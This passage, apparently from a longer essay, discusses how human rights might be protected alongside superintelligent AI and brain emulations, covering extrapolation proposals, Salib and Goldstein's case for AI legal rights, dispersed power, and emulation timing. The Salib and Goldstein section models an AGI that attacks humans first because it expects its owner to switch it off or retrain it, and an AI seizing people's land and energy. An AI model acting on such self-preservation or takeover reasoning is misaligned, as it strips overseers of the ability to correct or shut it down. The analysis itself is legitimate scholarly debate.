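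But the proposal gives no separate guarantee of anyone's rights. Better-informed people might still disagree about almost everything, or most of them might agree to sacrifice a minority. Yudkowsky's answer was to require less agreement to stop the AI from acting than to make it act. This would protect a minority from some harmful actions, but might also prevent the AI from rescuing people whom others were already mistreating. The designers would also have to decide whose wishes count. If every emulation counted separately, people could shift the result by copying themselves.

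Both plans also require engineers to give a superintelligence exactly the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do. Supporters can reply that any superintelligence will have some goals, so its makers might as well try to choose good ones. That argument supports research on how to give it those goals, but offers little reason to build the machine before the research succeeds.

### Legal rights for AI

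Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, want to protect humans by giving AGI systems rights. They are concerned with AGI whose goals conflict with people's. Under present law, such an AGI is its owner's property, and the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. The AGI therefore has good reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein illustrate this with invented payoffs, in which a higher number is better:

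| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the winner would control the courts. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help much either, since it already expects its owner to switch it off.

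Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then invent a vaccine in exchange for computing time and rely on a court to enforce the deal. If each side gains 3 from every trade, 1,667 trades give it 5,001, more than it could get by attacking. The AI would also have property to lose, so the threat of fines could deter it from lesser crimes.

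The total includes future trades at full value. Salib and Goldstein say that counting later trades for less would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That isn't always true. If each trade counts for a fraction d of the one before, even endless trade is worth only

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3 / (1 − d)

If d is 0.999, the total is 3,000, and attacking yields more than trading however long the trade lasts. The model still works if trades happen so quickly that the value hardly falls from one to the next. This is possible, since Salib and Goldstein expect billions of agreements.

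Each side also has to believe that the other will keep trading. If it expects an attack, attacking first is still its best choice. If long-run trade is worth 6,000 to each side, trading is the better choice only for a side that is more than 50% sure the other won't attack. If trade is worth 20,000, just over 6% is enough. Salib and Goldstein think that granting the rights would itself help build this confidence.

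A more serious problem is that humans may eventually have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply by appealing to comparative advantage. In their example, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 to do it because her half-hour is worth $500. Likewise, a superintelligence short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable. Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument fails if the AI is short of something humans also need, such as energy.

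Even when the principle applies, it shows only that trading with people is better for the AI than ignoring them. Suppose a technician does work worth $100 a day to the AI and accepts $60, so the AI gains $40. If the AI could make $70 a day from the technician's land and energy, and could seize them without risk or expense, it would gain more by seizing them. Salib and Goldstein's case is therefore strongest for AI that would lose a lot by attacking people, and much weaker for a superintelligence that would not.

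They also cite evidence that trade makes violence between humans less likely. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. But their article contains a warning from Portugal, where the Inquisition was powerful enough to seize the wealth of Jewish merchants even though this damaged the country's trade.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their workings private, because any of these could make them more dangerous. If lawmakers applied the same limits to emulations, people would lose some of their rights when they were uploaded.

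### Dispersed power under human institutions

The remaining possibility is to prevent anyone, human or machine, from gaining enough power to ignore everyone else's rights. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring how much influence humans are losing, limiting how much AI systems gain, and strengthening human control of important institutions. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing all this.

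Dividing AI among many owners would make a single dictatorship less likely, but wouldn't by itself protect ordinary people's power. Ten companies that no longer needed workers could ignore them as one could. People would also need powers that don't depend on their usefulness. A constitution might give every citizen a share of AI profits that no government could withdraw, or require several independent human officials to approve any use of armed force.

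The main objection to requiring human approval is that a country that waits for it may lose to one that doesn't, so each country has a reason to remove the safeguard. Rivals could agree to keep it, as they have sometimes agreed to limit weapons, but each would need to inspect the other's computers. Shulman's idea of inspectors who forget military secrets could help, but it requires emulations, which may not exist when countries first need such an agreement.

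Dispersing power is still the best place to start, because people can create these institutions now and correct them later. But a superintelligence able to defeat every human institution could ignore them, so people would also need some assurance about its goals before they built it. They should secure whatever guarantees they want while governments and companies still need their work and consent.

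### How the order of arrival affects rights

If emulations came first, biological humans could lose their bargaining power much as Kulveit and colleagues describe. Emulations could do the work, pay the taxes and staff the police. But some of the emulations who gained power would have grown up as humans with rights, and might have parents or children who were still biological. They might also own property under the same laws as everyone else. They would then have a selfish reason to oppose a law that let the state seize a retired human's savings, because it would put their own savings at risk.

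This protection could weaken if selection or editing changed the emulations' values. Fast emulations could also decide that laws written for slower minds were a nuisance.

If AI came first, whoever controlled it could decide who was uploaded. Emulations need so many chips that, even once computing was cheaper, there might not be enough for everyone who wanted to be uploaded. A government could reserve uploading for its supporters, which would give dying people a strong reason not to oppose it. Its leaders could also upload themselves, so citizens could no longer wait for a dictator to die.

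If no human controlled the AI, its goals would determine who was uploaded. A Sysop would presumably allow uploading for anyone who consented and had the resources. An AI that merely traded with humans might want payment, and people whose labour had lost its value might have little to offer except property. Competition between several AI owners would help, because someone refused by one could ask another.

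People would also need a right to refuse uploading. A superintelligence that could scan brains might upload someone without permission, to question them or put a copy to work. The most vulnerable would be people who had already preserved their brains in the hope of being uploaded later. They couldn't work, vote or sue, so they would depend entirely on others to follow their instructions.
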